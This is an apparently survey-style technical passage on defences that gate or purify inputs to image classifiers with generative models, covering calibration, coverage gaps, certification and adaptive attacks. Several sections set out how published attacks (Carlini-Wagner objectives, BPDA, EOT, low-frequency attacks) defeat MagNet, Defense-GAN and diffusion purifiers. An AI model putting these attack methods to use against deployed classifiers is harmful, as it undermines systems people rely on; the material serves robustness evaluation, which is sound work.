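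A larger sample narrows the spread. *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (2024), which calibrates an outlier detector for a control system, gives an example with 1,000 calibration points and the 961st as the threshold. The true acceptance rate then has about a 90% chance of being between 95% and 97%.

Foreign images in the calibration set harm a gate more than these fluctuations do. According to *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025), outliers in the calibration data usually make the test reject too rarely. Suppose 5% of the 999 calibration images, about 50, are foreign and have the largest errors. The 990th smallest error, which sets the threshold, then belongs to a foreign image. The gate still rejects few clean inputs, but its threshold is far larger than clean images alone would require.

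### Shifted inputs, rare groups and attacks

The guarantee also assumes that new images come from the same source as the calibration images. This fails if, for example, the calibration images were taken in morning light and the new ones in afternoon light. If the designer knows how much more likely each kind of image has become, weighting the calibration errors accordingly restores the guarantee. For slow, unknown drift, a weaker bound holds with equal weights. If the new distribution differs from the old one by a total variation distance of 0.01, meaning that the probability of any event differs by at most one percentage point, the bound on the rejection rate rises from 1% to about 3%. Nobody knows the size of the drift exactly in advance, so in practice this bound is only a guide.

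Even without any shift, a gate may reject some kinds of image more often than others. If photographs with a person in the foreground make up 1% of the source, a gate could reject every one of them, accept everything else, and meet its 1% target. Setting a separate threshold for each group of images solves this, as long as the gate can classify new images by group and the designer has enough calibration images from each. But a group that the generator reconstructs badly will then get a larger τ, so its accepted images will lie farther from anything the certificate covers.

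Conformal calibration limits how often the gate rejects clean images. It gives no guarantee for attacked inputs, because they don't come from the clean distribution. The calibration also doesn't use labels, so accepting an ambiguous digit counts as a success if such digits occur in the source.

### Why a sample cannot give a worst-case bound

No finite test can show that every real image from the source lies within τ of the range. Suppose a designer fixes τ, tests 1,000 fresh images and finds no error above it. If the true share of images above τ is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.003. At 95% confidence, then, up to 0.3% of images could still exceed τ, or 3,000 a day for a system that processes a million images daily. Lowering this limit to one in a million would take about three million test images with no error above τ.

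The sample also gives little information about how large the rare errors are. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, give the example of a function that is zero except for a triangular spike of height a and total width 2/a². With a = 100, the maximum is 100, but a thousand random draws from a bell curve would all miss the spike about 92% of the time.

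A gate doesn't need the worst-case bound, because it measures the reconstruction error of each input as it arrives. The bound would matter to a designer who left out the gate and assumed that real inputs are close to the generator's range.

### Real images that the generator leaves out

Tests of real generators have found large gaps, despite the limit theorem that Samangouei and colleagues relied on. In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* (2019), Bau, Zhu and colleagues examined GANs trained on LSUN, a large collection of photographs of scenes such as bedrooms and churches. They used a second network to label every pixel with one of 336 object classes, and compared 10,000 generated images with 10,000 real ones. The church generator's images contained too few people, cars and fences.

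The Fréchet segmentation distance summarises the differences by comparing the averages and covariances of the pixel counts for all classes. The distance between two random samples of real bedroom photographs was 5.57. Of three bedroom generators, WGAN-GP, the oldest, scored 428.4, Progressive GAN scored 85.2 and StyleGAN scored 22.6. Newer generators were clearly better, but StyleGAN still produced too few doors, wardrobes and people.

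A generator that rarely produces images of people might still be able to do so from some unusual code. Bau and colleagues tested this by trying to reconstruct individual photographs. Gradient descent on the code, the method Defense-GAN uses, failed on the 15-layer Progressive GAN even for images the GAN had produced. A gate that uses this search could therefore reject images that are exactly in the generator's range.

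They therefore split the generator into early and late layers, and searched for the best input to the late layers alone. The late layers can produce everything the whole generator can, and possibly more, so an image they cannot produce is also outside the generator's range. On 100 generated images, this search was more than 99% accurate. When it was applied to real photographs, large human figures and the parallel lines of a fence were missing from the reconstructions, rather than blurred or distorted. Because the search stayed close to values that the early layers can produce, this is strong evidence, but not proof, that such photographs lie outside the generator's range.

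These omissions are a problem for a gate because a missing object may add little to the L2 error. If a person covers 1% of a picture and the reconstruction is off by 0.3 in each of those pixels, the L2 error is the same as if every pixel were off by 0.03. A threshold loose enough for ordinary blur could therefore accept a street scene whose reconstruction has lost a pedestrian, and the certificate would then apply to a street without that pedestrian.

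### Real photographs reconstruct worse than generated ones

Much larger autoencoders also show a gap. Image generators such as Stable Diffusion produce a compact code, then use a decoder to turn it into a picture. In *AEROBLADE*, Ricker, Lukovnikov and Fischer (2024) used the autoencoders of such systems to detect generated images. They tested 1,000 images from each of seven generators and 1,000 real photographs from LAION-5B, a collection of web images. For each image, they computed the reconstruction error with three autoencoders and kept the smallest. They measured the error with LPIPS, a perceptual distance that compares how an image-recognition network responds to an image and its reconstruction.

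Generated images had consistently lower errors than real ones. Ranking the images by error separated the two groups with a mean average precision of 0.992, where 1 is perfect and about 0.5 is chance. The score depended on the autoencoder. For images from Stable Diffusion 1.1, it was 0.989 with that model's own autoencoder but only 0.593 with the autoencoder from another generator, Kandinsky 2.1.

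Ricker and colleagues explain that generated images lie on the surface the decoder can produce, while the autoencoder maps real images to the closest point on it. The encoder could also contribute to the gap, because it makes a single pass and may miss a better code. Either way, a designer who calibrated a gate on the generator's own images would set τ much too low and reject many real photographs. The errors were also largest in complex regions, so such a gate would tend to reject busy scenes more often than plain ones.

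### How well a learned set covers real variation

Wong and Kolter measured coverage in a setting closer to certification. They trained a generator on pairs of images, each an original x and an altered version x̃, such as the same scene in different light. The generator g takes both a code and the original, and the learned perturbation set is

S(x) = { g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ r }

where r is a radius in the latent space. To be useful for robustness, the set should contain a close approximation of every real alteration. Wong and Kolter therefore computed, for each test pair, the smallest squared difference between x̃ and any image in S(x), using gradient descent.

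The average error was 0.005 for twelve kinds of corruption to CIFAR-10 images, including fog and blur, and 0.006 for changes of lighting in photographs of real scenes. For rotated, scaled and shifted MNIST digits, the search reduced the error to 0.11, from 0.29 with a single pass through the encoder. For random pixel noise on MNIST, the error stayed between 0.25 and 0.27 even after the search. A short code can represent fog or a rotation far more easily than independent changes to every pixel.

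These are averages per pixel value, so the error over a whole image is much larger. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a mean squared error of 0.005 corresponds to an L2 distance of about 3.9. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is many times the L2 budgets of 0.25 and 0.5 in Meng and Chen's tests on the same dataset. An approximation that looks excellent to a person may therefore still be farther from the real image than any certified margin covers.

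They also had to choose the radius r, which sets how much of the latent space is included. They encoded held-out pairs and took the largest radius any of them needed, arguing that too large a set is usually safer than one that leaves out real alterations. By the same ranking argument as for τ, with 1,000 held-out pairs, a new pair would need a larger radius about once in 1,001 cases on average.

Wider coverage lowered the classifier's accuracy under attack. For the CIFAR-10 corruptions, radii of 2.7, 3.9 and 10.2 contained 25%, 50% and 75% of the encoded pairs. A classifier trained against attacks within the set had 72.1% accuracy under attack at the smallest radius, 66.1% at the middle one and 55.6% at the largest.

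### Foreign images that reconstruct well

A gate can also fail in the opposite way, by accepting an image that doesn't belong to the task because its reconstruction error is small. Bouman and Heskes trained an autoencoder with a two-dimensional latent space on the MNIST digits 4, 5 and 7, then searched that space for points that decoded to images the autoencoder reconstructed well. The point (−4.2, −5.2) produced a shape that shared features with the digits but resembled none of them. Its reconstruction error was 0.014, while the lowest error on any training image was 8.47. Any threshold that accepted even one training image would therefore accept this shape too.

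In another run, on the digits 0 and 1, they found a blend of the two with an error of 0.022, while every training image had an error of at least 1.61. The blend's code was (0.535, −0.353), between the codes of the two digits. A bounded certified set Z could easily exclude the odd shape from the first run, but probably not the blend.

Bouman and Heskes found their examples by searching, and such regions didn't appear every time. They depended on the choice of digits and the random starting weights, and sometimes vanished after one round of training and came back after the next. The problem is therefore hard to rule out by testing, since a gate that looks sound may develop such a region after retraining.

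Ricker and colleagues' results show a similar reversal on a larger scale. Stable Diffusion 2's autoencoder reconstructed images from Midjourney, a commercial generator whose own autoencoder is not public, better than it did real photographs. A gate using that autoencoder and the same perceptual distance would accept synthetic images more readily than the real photographs it was meant to accept.

### Tight and loose thresholds

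Once the generator, the search and the source of images are fixed, a designer can choose the rejection rate or the threshold τ, but not both. If the 990th smallest error among 999 clean MNIST digits were 3.2, a gate with a 1% target rejection rate would need τ = 3.2. In L2, that is about the size of the change from turning ten pixels from black to white, which may be enough to close the top of a 4 and make it a 9. The gate could therefore admit inputs that differ from every certified image in the strokes that decide the label.

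Suppose the designer can certify a margin of only 0.5 around the reconstructions. Setting τ to 0.5 would keep every accepted input within that margin, but the gate would reject well over half of the clean digits and keep only those the generator reconstructs best. A better generator lowers the reconstruction errors of real images, which allows a smaller τ at the same rejection rate. But if the improvement comes from a longer latent code, the verifier must cover a larger latent space and the gate must run a harder search on every input.

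## How adaptive attacks passed the gates

MagNet and Defense-GAN did well in their designers' tests, but by 2019 adaptive attacks had defeated both. Adaptive attacks later removed most of the reported protection of purifiers built on diffusion models, which rely on a similar idea.

### MagNet: the threshold becomes part of the attacker's objective

Against an undefended classifier, the Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the image x′ that minimises

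‖x′ − x‖² + a · ℓ(x′)

The first term keeps the change small. The second, ℓ(x′), is how far the target class's score falls below the highest score of any other class, and it is zero once the target class leads. The attack uses binary search to choose the constant a, which balances the two terms.

To attack MagNet, Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, computed the classification loss on the reconstructions and added a third term for the detectors:

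‖x′ − x‖² + a · Σ ℓ(Rⱼ(x′)) + b · Σ max(Dⱼ(x′) − τⱼ, 0)

Here Rⱼ(x′) is the reconstruction from the j-th reformer, Dⱼ(x′) is the error the j-th detector measures, and τⱼ is that detector's threshold. Suppose the attacker wants a 4 labelled as a 9. The classifier scores one reformer's output 12 for "4" and 7 for "9", so the classification loss is 5. One detector measures an error of 0.034 against a threshold of 0.030, which adds 0.004. Gradient descent lowers both losses together. Once the error drops below 0.030, even to 0.0299, that detector adds nothing to the loss and the attack can focus on changing the label.

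Carlini and Wagner accepted MagNet's assumption that the attacker doesn't know the defence's parameters. They trained 32 autoencoders of their own and attacked them together by summing their losses. An image that gets past 32 different autoencoders will probably get past another one trained for the same task. As safety margins, they required the wrong class to lead by at least one point and set stricter detection thresholds than MagNet's, rejecting 1% of clean images instead of 0.1%.

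The attack succeeded on 99% of MNIST images and 100% of CIFAR-10 images. The mean L2 change rose from 1.64 without the defence to 2.25 with it on MNIST, and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10. A change of 2.25 is about equal to turning five pixels from black to white. A change of 0.45 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image shifts each colour value by about two steps on the 0 to 255 scale.

Meng and Chen had relied on the reformer to repair whatever the detectors let through. Carlini and Wagner's images were close enough to pass the detectors, and the classifier still mislabeled them after the reformer had processed them. Choosing a reformer at random didn't help, because the attack was designed to work on many of them.

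An attacker can get past MagNet without knowing it is there. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples*, attacked the plain classifier and then submitted the results to a MagNet they had trained themselves. They added a multiple of the L1 norm to the Carlini-Wagner objective. At every step, their method resets a pixel to its original value if its change is below a cut-off and shrinks the larger changes, so the attack concentrates on the pixels that matter. About 90% of the resulting images got past MagNet on MNIST and 80% on CIFAR-10, compared with 10% and 52% of ordinary Carlini-Wagner images.

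On MNIST, Lu and colleagues varied how far the wrong class had to lead in the classifier's raw scores. Accuracy dipped at leads between 10 and 20, where the reformer was already failing but the detectors were not yet effective. With larger leads, the images were farther from normal digits, and the detectors rejected more of them. Lu and colleagues could not reproduce the strong results in the MagNet paper, so the original networks might have done somewhat better.

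### APE-GAN: a reconstruction farther from the original

APE-GAN, another defence from 2017, uses a generator trained on FGSM images that takes a whole image instead of a short code and returns a cleaned version. Carlini and Wagner included this generator in the loss and ran their usual attack, which succeeded every time. The defence raised the mean L2 change only from 2.04 to 2.17 on MNIST and from 0.43 to 0.72 on CIFAR-10.

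The attacked images were on average 4.3 away from the originals before cleaning and 5.8 away after it. Cleaning also made faint lines that the attack had added more pronounced. A network that moves attacked images back towards the originals during training can therefore move them farther away when the attacker optimises against it.

### Approximate gradients through a projection

MagNet and APE-GAN need only one pass through a network, so an attacker can compute their gradients by ordinary backpropagation. Defense-GAN runs a long search, and PixelDefend, a defence from the same period, rebuilds the image pixel by pixel to find a more probable one nearby. Exact gradients through these procedures tend to vanish or explode. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) showed in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that an attacker can often succeed without exact gradients.

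Write g for the reconstruction step, so that the whole system computes f(g(x)). By the chain rule, its gradient combines the slope of g at x with the gradient of f at g(x). The second part is easy to compute and the first is the obstacle. But a good reconstruction of an ordinary image looks much like the image itself, so g(x) ≈ x, and the function that returns its input unchanged has a slope of 1. The attacker can therefore use

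∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at the point g(x)

At each step, the attacker runs the real defence on the current image, computes the gradient of f at the reconstruction, and applies that gradient to the image as if g were not there. Athalye and colleagues call this Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA).

To see why BPDA works, suppose g rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth. Its slope is zero almost everywhere, so an exact gradient gives the attacker no information. But if a pixel rises from 0.42 to 0.62, the rounded value rises from 0.4 to 0.6. The approximation captures this overall trend even though it is wrong at each point. Athalye and colleagues found that BPDA often needs more steps than an exact gradient would, because each step is slightly off.

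If the defence also uses random numbers, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. This is called expectation over transformation, or EOT.

PixelDefend's designers thought an attack on the complete system was impractical, and they reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attacks that changed no colour value by more than 0.031. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to cut that accuracy to 9% within the same limit. They studied nine defences, all accepted at one machine-learning conference in 2018, and found that seven relied on unusable gradients. Six of those seven, all but Defense-GAN, failed completely.

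### Defense-GAN: attacks made with its own generator

Samangouei and colleagues had tried to attack Defense-GAN by tracing gradients back through its search. Even the Carlini-Wagner attack, which doesn't limit the size of the change, fooled their most vulnerable model only about 30% of the time and their most robust model less than 5%. Athalye and colleagues took this as a sign that the attack was broken. An attacker who can make changes of any size can replace a 3 with an ordinary 8, so a working attack should always succeed.

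Their first attack avoids the search altogether. It looks for an adversarial image among the generator's own outputs, by minimising over codes z

‖G(z) − x‖² + a · ℓ(G(z))

starting from the code that best reconstructs x. Gradients need to pass through the generator only once. On MNIST the attack always found an image that the classifier mislabelled, with a mean L2 change of about 2.1, compared with 1.45 for an undefended classifier.

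Each of these images is exactly in the generator's range, so d(x′) = 0. A perfect projection would return it unchanged, and the classifier would mislabel it. A gate that measured exact distance would also score these images as closer to the range than nearly any genuine digit.

The actual Defense-GAN resisted this attack because its search returned a slightly different image, and the difference was often enough to restore the right label. Athalye and colleagues therefore used BPDA, treating the search as if it returned its input. This lowered accuracy to 55%, and the largest successful change was 0.0051 on their per-pixel scale.

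Ilyas and colleagues closed the gap in 2019, in a revision of their work with Jalal as first author. They returned to searching among generated images, but added noise to allow for the errors of the defence's own search. Given a digit x with a known label, the attack looks for the code z that maximises

the average over random directions u of M(G(z) + σu)

subject to ‖G(z) − x‖ / 784 ≤ 0.0051. Here u has length 1, σ is the size of the noise, and M is the lead of the best wrong class over the right one. Instead of one image with a wrong label, the attack looks for a point where most of the surrounding images also have a wrong label. If Defense-GAN's search then returns a slightly different image, the label is probably still wrong.

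An attack with σ = 0.5 and 100 noise samples per step cut accuracy on the 10,000 MNIST test images to 3% against the version Athalye and colleagues had attacked, which ran 20,000 search steps from each of 20 starts. With Samangouei and colleagues' own settings of 200 steps and 10 starts, the reconstructions varied much more from run to run. Against these settings, Ilyas and colleagues tried noise sizes from 1 to 3.5 for each image and cut accuracy to 5%, so the less thorough search raised accuracy by about two percentage points.

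A footnote in the 2019 version describes Invert-and-Classify, their own earlier defence, as "not a defense we propose to use".

### How large a change of 4.0 is

Athalye and colleagues divide the L2 norm by the number of pixels. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so 0.0051 corresponds to an L2 change of about 4.0. The same change would result from turning 16 pixels from black to white, or shifting every pixel by 0.14.

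A budget of 4.0 is large for MNIST. Ilyas and colleagues tested their own adversarially trained classifier at 1.5 and 2.5. A change of 4.0 can add or remove a short stroke, so some of the successful images may look like a different digit to a person too. Defense-GAN fails at a budget of 4.0, but we can therefore infer little from the 3% about how it would do at 1.0. The smaller average of 2.1 for images that defeat a perfect projection is more worrying, since it is below the 2.25 that MagNet required.

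Defense-GAN had withstood FGSM perturbations with an L2 norm of up to 8.4. Later attacks did far more damage with perturbations less than half that size because they targeted the whole system.

### Diffusion models: the same hope with a better generator

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. To purify an input, the defence first mixes in random noise,

x_noisy = √α · x + √(1 − α) · noise

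where α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the image survives. A network then removes the noise over many small steps, and the classifier reads the result. The designers expected the added noise to drown the attacker's changes and the denoising to bring back a natural image. There is no short latent code here and no certified set. The hope that a generative model will remove an attack is the same as in Defense-GAN.

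DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues proposed in 2022, is the best-known purifier of this kind. In its original tests on CIFAR-10, it kept 70.64% accuracy against AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, which could change each colour value by up to 8/255, or about 0.031. Storing every denoising step for an exact gradient takes a lot of memory, so Nie's team used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation numerically.

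Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, found that the adjoint method gave poor gradients. They replaced the long denoising process with a shorter one that removes the same total noise, and computed gradients directly through it. Their attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps and pulls the image back within the perturbation limit after each one. They averaged the gradients over 20 random draws. DiffPure's accuracy fell to 46.84%, compared with 74.38% when the same attack used the adjoint method.

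BPDA was much weaker here than against PixelDefend. It left DiffPure at 81.45% and GDMP, a purifier that uses the input to guide the denoising, at 75.59%, while Lee and Kim's attack reduced GDMP to 24.06%. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) suggests that this is because diffusion purifiers make large structured changes even to clean images. Treating them as if they returned their input is therefore a bad approximation, although it works well for blurring or JPEG compression.

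Two other attacks gave nearly the same robust accuracy for DiffPure. *DiffAttack* (2023), which adds losses at intermediate denoising steps, reduced it to 46.88%. *ADBM* (2024) reduced it to 45.83% using PGD with full gradients and many random draws. A later evaluation found an even lower figure, although the agreement between attacks had suggested that these estimates were accurate.

### Correct gradients and repeated attempts

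Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, found errors in earlier programs for computing exact gradients, such as averaging over too few random draws and rounding time differently in the forward and backward passes. The worst case was MimicDiffusion, which starts from pure noise and uses the input only to guide the denoising. Gradients reach the input only through this guidance, which requires second derivatives that the usual software switches off by default, so the original attackers had almost no useful gradient. MimicDiffusion's reported accuracy was 92.67%. With second derivatives switched on, it was 2.73% when all 128 purifications had to give the right label, and 25.78% by majority vote.

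The number of purifications matters because each run uses new random noise. Suppose an attacked image gets a wrong label in 10% of runs. A single test will usually count the defence as successful, but an attacker who submits the image ten times has a 65% chance of at least one success. Wang, Fu and colleagues had already warned in *DiffHammer* (2024) that a single test understates this risk. Kassis and colleagues counted DiffPure as robust on an image only if all ten purifications gave the right label, which happened for 17.19% of images. With a majority vote over the ten, DiffPure was robust on 39.45% of images.

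The right figure depends on the use. The stricter figure fits a spam filter that keeps no record of past attempts, because an attacker can keep trying. A login system that blocks users after a few attempts is less exposed. Strict scoring lowers accuracy on clean images only slightly, from 91.02% by majority vote to 89.06%, so it doesn't explain the low score under attack.

Kassis and colleagues also tried a low-frequency attack, which passes the image through learned smoothing filters so that neighbouring pixels change together. Ordinary attacks alter neighbouring pixels in unrelated ways, which the noise DiffPure adds can easily hide. The low-frequency attack is limited by LPIPS, the perceptual distance that Ricker and colleagues used, rather than by a norm. Even with a majority vote over 128 purifications, DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped to about 3%. On ImageNet it dropped to zero.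 These changes fall outside the 8/255 budget, so the result doesn't contradict the earlier ones, but it shows that DiffPure's remaining protection depends on the kind of change the attacker makes.

| Attack on DiffPure, CIFAR-10 | Method | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Original test (2022) | AutoAttack, adjoint gradients | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | PGD through a shortened process | 46.84% |
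| *DiffAttack* | Losses at intermediate steps | 46.88% |
| *ADBM* | PGD with full gradients | 45.83% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Corrected gradients, majority of 10 runs | 39.45% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Corrected gradients, all 10 runs correct | 17.19% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Low-frequency changes, majority of 128 runs | 2.7–3.1% |

The classifiers and test images differ somewhat between rows, so small differences mean little. All rows except the last use the budget of 8/255.

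### What purification does to an attacked image

Liu and Wei (2025) found in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* that purification moves attacked images further from the originals. On CIFAR-10, the average L2 distance from the clean image rose from 1.08 to 3.64 after purification, and a measure of visual similarity fell from 0.965 to 0.796. APE-GAN had shown the same pattern eight years earlier. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* finds that purification rarely restores the original response, and more often smooths the attacker's changes into a consistent direction.

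Most of the movement comes from the purifier's random noise. Liu and Wei purified many slightly altered copies of an image, which started about 1.0 from their centre. This spread grew to 3.28 when each run used fresh noise, but shrank to 0.24 when every run used the same noise. So purification draws nearby images together, but around a point that depends on the noise and is usually not the clean image.

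Liu and Wei gave the attacker the exact random numbers the defence would use. Accuracy dropped from 71.9% to 23.7% on CIFAR-10, and from 63.7% to 29.5% on ImageNet with a budget of 4/255. They attribute the remaining accuracy to real protection from the shrinking, and the lost accuracy to the attacker's difficulty in predicting the randomness. In practice an attacker can't know the random numbers in advance, so 23.7% is pessimistic for a single attempt. Averaging over random draws doesn't fully make up for not knowing them, since the resulting changes had a correlation of only 0.17 with the best changes for a given draw.

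The purifier's random movement is itself a problem for a gate that compares each input with its purified version and rejects large differences. The purified image is on average about 3.6 from the clean one, and the attacked image only about 1.1, so the difference would mostly reflect the purifier's noise. The designer would have to set the threshold well above the size of the attack.

### Where robust accuracy stands in 2026

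Some newer purifiers have much higher reported accuracy under attack. *TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026) adjusts the input step by step towards a target that combines denoised versions at several noise levels. Its best version kept 88.57% accuracy against PGD on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, compared with about 65% for adversarially trained classifiers in the same table. However, this attack used a one-step approximation of the gradient.

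They also ran AutoAttack through the full purification process on 128 images. The basic version kept 71.09% accuracy, and a version with an extra model trained on examples of attacks kept 87.50%. With 128 images, chance alone could move the second figure by about six points either way. The extra model also helped against the low-frequency attack, where the version using it kept 90.10% on samples of 64 images while a DiffPure variant scored zero.

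These are the highest current figures for attacks through a whole purifier, and they come from a much more careful test than Defense-GAN's. For example, Wesego and Rooshenas checked that accuracy stayed high when they removed a step that might have blocked gradients. But DiffPure's designers had also attacked their complete system, and Lee and Kim cut DiffPure's figure by a third within a year. The plain version of TARO is also weaker against L2-bounded changes, where it kept about 69% at a budget of 0.5.

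*PurSAMERE* (2026) purifies images by minimising an expected reconstruction error. It fixes its random numbers and reveals them to the attacker, so the attacker faces a fixed defence. Its accuracy under 20 steps of BPDA was 69.08%, compared with 39.16% for the best earlier method. BPDA badly underestimated how vulnerable DiffPure and GDMP were, so a full-gradient attack would be a more convincing test. *NADD* (2026) follows Lee and Kim's advice more closely. It notes that the adjoint method can overstate accuracy, and it averages its attacks over 20 random draws.

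A purifier can also weaken a classifier that is already robust. Lee and Kim put a diffusion purifier in front of an adversarially trained classifier, and accuracy under attack fell from 69.03% to 58.24%. Athalye and colleagues had found no added robustness when they combined PixelDefend with adversarial training.

### What the attacks refuted

Athalye and colleagues found adversarial images at distance zero from the generator's range, so a gate that measures this distance cannot detect every attack. Projecting an image onto the range does not always remove an attack either, because the classifier can mislabel the reconstruction. Difficult gradients, secret parameters and random noise slowed attackers down but did not stop them.

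The inequality d(x) ≤ ‖x − G(z*)‖ still holds under these attacks. Carlini and Wagner's images passed MagNet's detectors because they were close to something the autoencoder could produce. MagNet and Defense-GAN failed because their designers expected an image close to the model's possible outputs to be classified correctly.

If a certificate proved the correct label throughout Z, Athalye and colleagues' first attack could not succeed there, however good its gradients. The attacker would have to use a code outside Z, or move the input towards a region with a certificate for a different label. Neither MagNet nor Defense-GAN had a certificate or checked where the code lay, so we can't infer from their failures how robust a system with both would be.

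## Guarantees when the classifier reads the original input

When a gate only decides whether to let an input x through, and the classifier f reads x itself, a designer needs a certificate for the reconstruction G(z*) and also has to prove something about the images near the generator's range.

### A margin around every certified image

Suppose a verifier has proved that f keeps the label y within distance τ of every certified image:

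for all z in Z and all x′ with ‖x′ − G(z)‖ ≤ τ, f(x′) = y

Suppose also that the gate accepts x only if it has found a code z* in Z with ‖x − G(z*)‖ ≤ τ. Every accepted x is then one of the images x′ that the verifier's statement covers, so f(x) = y.

These images form a thickened version of the certified part of the range. The result holds for every such x, whether it is an ordinary photograph, an attacked image or static. By contrast, calibrating τ on clean images gives a probability that holds for one source of images.

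The condition limits which sets a designer can certify. If two certified sets have different labels, such as 4 and 9, every image in one must be more than 2τ from every image in the other. Otherwise, the image halfway between some 4 and some 9 would lie within τ of both, and f would have to give it two labels. With τ = 3.2 in L2, the distance must exceed 6.4, equivalent to turning about 41 pixels from black to white. A generator that can turn a 4 gradually into a 9 also produces the images in between, and the designer has to leave a wide range of their codes out of Z.

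### Why a certificate on the range alone is not enough

Without the margin, the conclusion can fail even if the generator, the search and the certificate are all perfect. For example, images with two pixels can be drawn as points in a plane. The generator is G(z) = (z, 0) for z between 0 and 1, so its range is a segment of the horizontal axis. The classifier f answers "yes" below a height of 0.05 and "no" at or above it. Every generated image has height 0, so the certificate "f answers yes for every z in Z" is true.

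Suppose the gate uses τ = 0.1 and the input is (0.5, 0.08). The closest generated image is (0.5, 0), at a distance of 0.08, so the gate accepts the input. But the input's height is above 0.05, so f outputs "no".

The guarantee would hold for any threshold below 0.05, but the designer can't determine this from the certificate, which would still be true if the classifier changed its answer at a height of 0.001. In this example, only one direction leads away from the range. With a 784-pixel image and a two-number code, there are 782 such directions, and a certificate on the range doesn't restrict f in any of them.

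### How a verifier covers the thickened range

A verifier can handle the thickened range by treating the reconstruction error as an extra input. It replaces G(z) with

G(z) + e

where e is a list of numbers, one per pixel, each between −τ and τ. The joined network now takes both z and e, and the verifier proves that f returns y for every permitted pair. This covers every image within τ of the range in L∞. For an L2 margin, the verifier limits the length of e instead.

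The extra input leaves less room for error in the verifier's own approximations. In the earlier toy case, G produced the image (z, 1 − z) and f output "yes" when the two pixels added up to more than 0.5. Splitting the codes into four intervals was enough for the proof, because it let the verifier bound the sum between 0.75 and 1.25. If each pixel may also be off by 0.15, the true sum lies between 0.7 and 1.3, so f still always outputs "yes". But the verifier's bounds widen to 0.45 and 1.55, and the proof fails. With eight intervals, the bounds are 0.575 and 1.425, and the proof succeeds again. In a 784-pixel image, the same error in every pixel could change the sum by almost 118.

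Adding e also gives up much of the benefit of using a generator. Katz and colleagues, who verified the aircraft controller, point out that the number of cells in a grid grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Their generator takes four numbers, two for the aircraft's state and two for the latent code, and produces 128 pixels. Cutting each of the four inputs in half gives 16 pieces. With an error for every pixel there are 132 inputs, and cutting each in half gives about 5 × 10³⁹ pieces. A verifier can leave the errors uncut and enclose them in one large box, but its bounds are then looser. Some statements also become false because f changes its label within τ of the range, and a larger computer doesn't help with those.

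A designer can sometimes avoid the extra inputs by splitting the proof in two. First, the verifier proves that the score for y leads every other score by at least m on all certified images, which requires searching only over z. Second, it proves that this lead changes by at most L per unit of distance. Then f keeps its label at every distance below the margin m/L. In the plane example, suppose the lead is 0.05 minus the height. It equals 0.05 everywhere on the range and changes by 1 per unit of distance, so the margin is 0.05, which is exactly the distance at which the label can change. For ordinary deep networks, the provable value of L is often so large that the margin is tiny.

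The gate can also use a run-time check that needs no margin. Once it finds z* in Z, it has the certified label y, so it can run f on x and reject the input if the output is not y. Every accepted input then gets the certified label. Unlike this check, the proof over the thickened range shows in advance that f outputs the certified label on every input that passes the distance test. Without that proof, an attacker may be able to force rejections with very small changes to the input.

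### Converting between norms

The result holds only if the gate and the verifier measure distance in the same norm. Papers on generators usually report the mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared differences over all n pixel values. The conversions are

L2 = √(n × MSE) and L∞ ≤ L2 ≤ √n × L∞

The same MSE is therefore a larger L2 distance in a larger image:

| Image | Pixel values | L2 distance at an MSE of 0.005 | L2 distance if every value is off by 0.01 |
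|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 16, grey | 128 | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 28 × 28, grey (MNIST) | 784 | 1.98 | 0.28 |
| 32 × 32, colour (CIFAR-10) | 3,072 | 3.92 | 0.55 |
| 96 × 96, grey | 9,216 | 6.79 | 0.96 |

An MSE of 0.005 on MNIST corresponds to an L2 distance of about 2.0. In Athalye and colleagues' 2018 experiments, perturbations with an average L2 distance of 1.45 fooled an undefended classifier. Such a classifier cannot have a certified margin of 2.0 around typical digits, because it misclassifies some inputs within that distance. A gate with τ = 2.0 would accept many inputs that the certificate doesn't cover.

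Converting to L∞ is no easier. If the error is spread evenly, an MSE of 0.005 means that each pixel is off by 0.07. But the same MSE could come from three pixels that are off by 1 and a fourth that is off by almost 1. To cover the worst case, the verifier would have to allow an error of 1 in every pixel, and that range includes every possible image.

The gate can avoid the conversion by measuring the error in the verifier's norm. The search can still minimise L2, because the gate can compute any norm of x − G(z*) once the search returns z*. But the code with the lowest L2 error may have a large L∞ error, so the gate may reject more clean images.

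### Verifying an aircraft's steering with generated images

The most developed use of generators in verification is in control, where a network reads a camera image and chooses an action. The action moves the vehicle, which changes the next image. A proof has to cover many steps of this loop.

In Katz and colleagues' system, a camera on the right wing of a small aircraft films the runway as the aircraft taxis at 5 metres per second. The state is the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error. A network estimates both from the image, and a fixed formula turns the estimates into a steering angle. The images come from a flight simulator. The generator takes the true state and a two-number latent code for variation the state leaves out, such as how much of a centreline dash is visible.

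The proof has four steps:

1. Divide the possible states into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells.
2. For each cell, find the smallest and largest steering angle that the network can choose, over all states in the cell and all latent codes in the certified set.
3. Compute every cell that the aircraft could reach in the next time step with any of those angles.
4. Mark a cell as safe if no chain of such steps leads off the runway.

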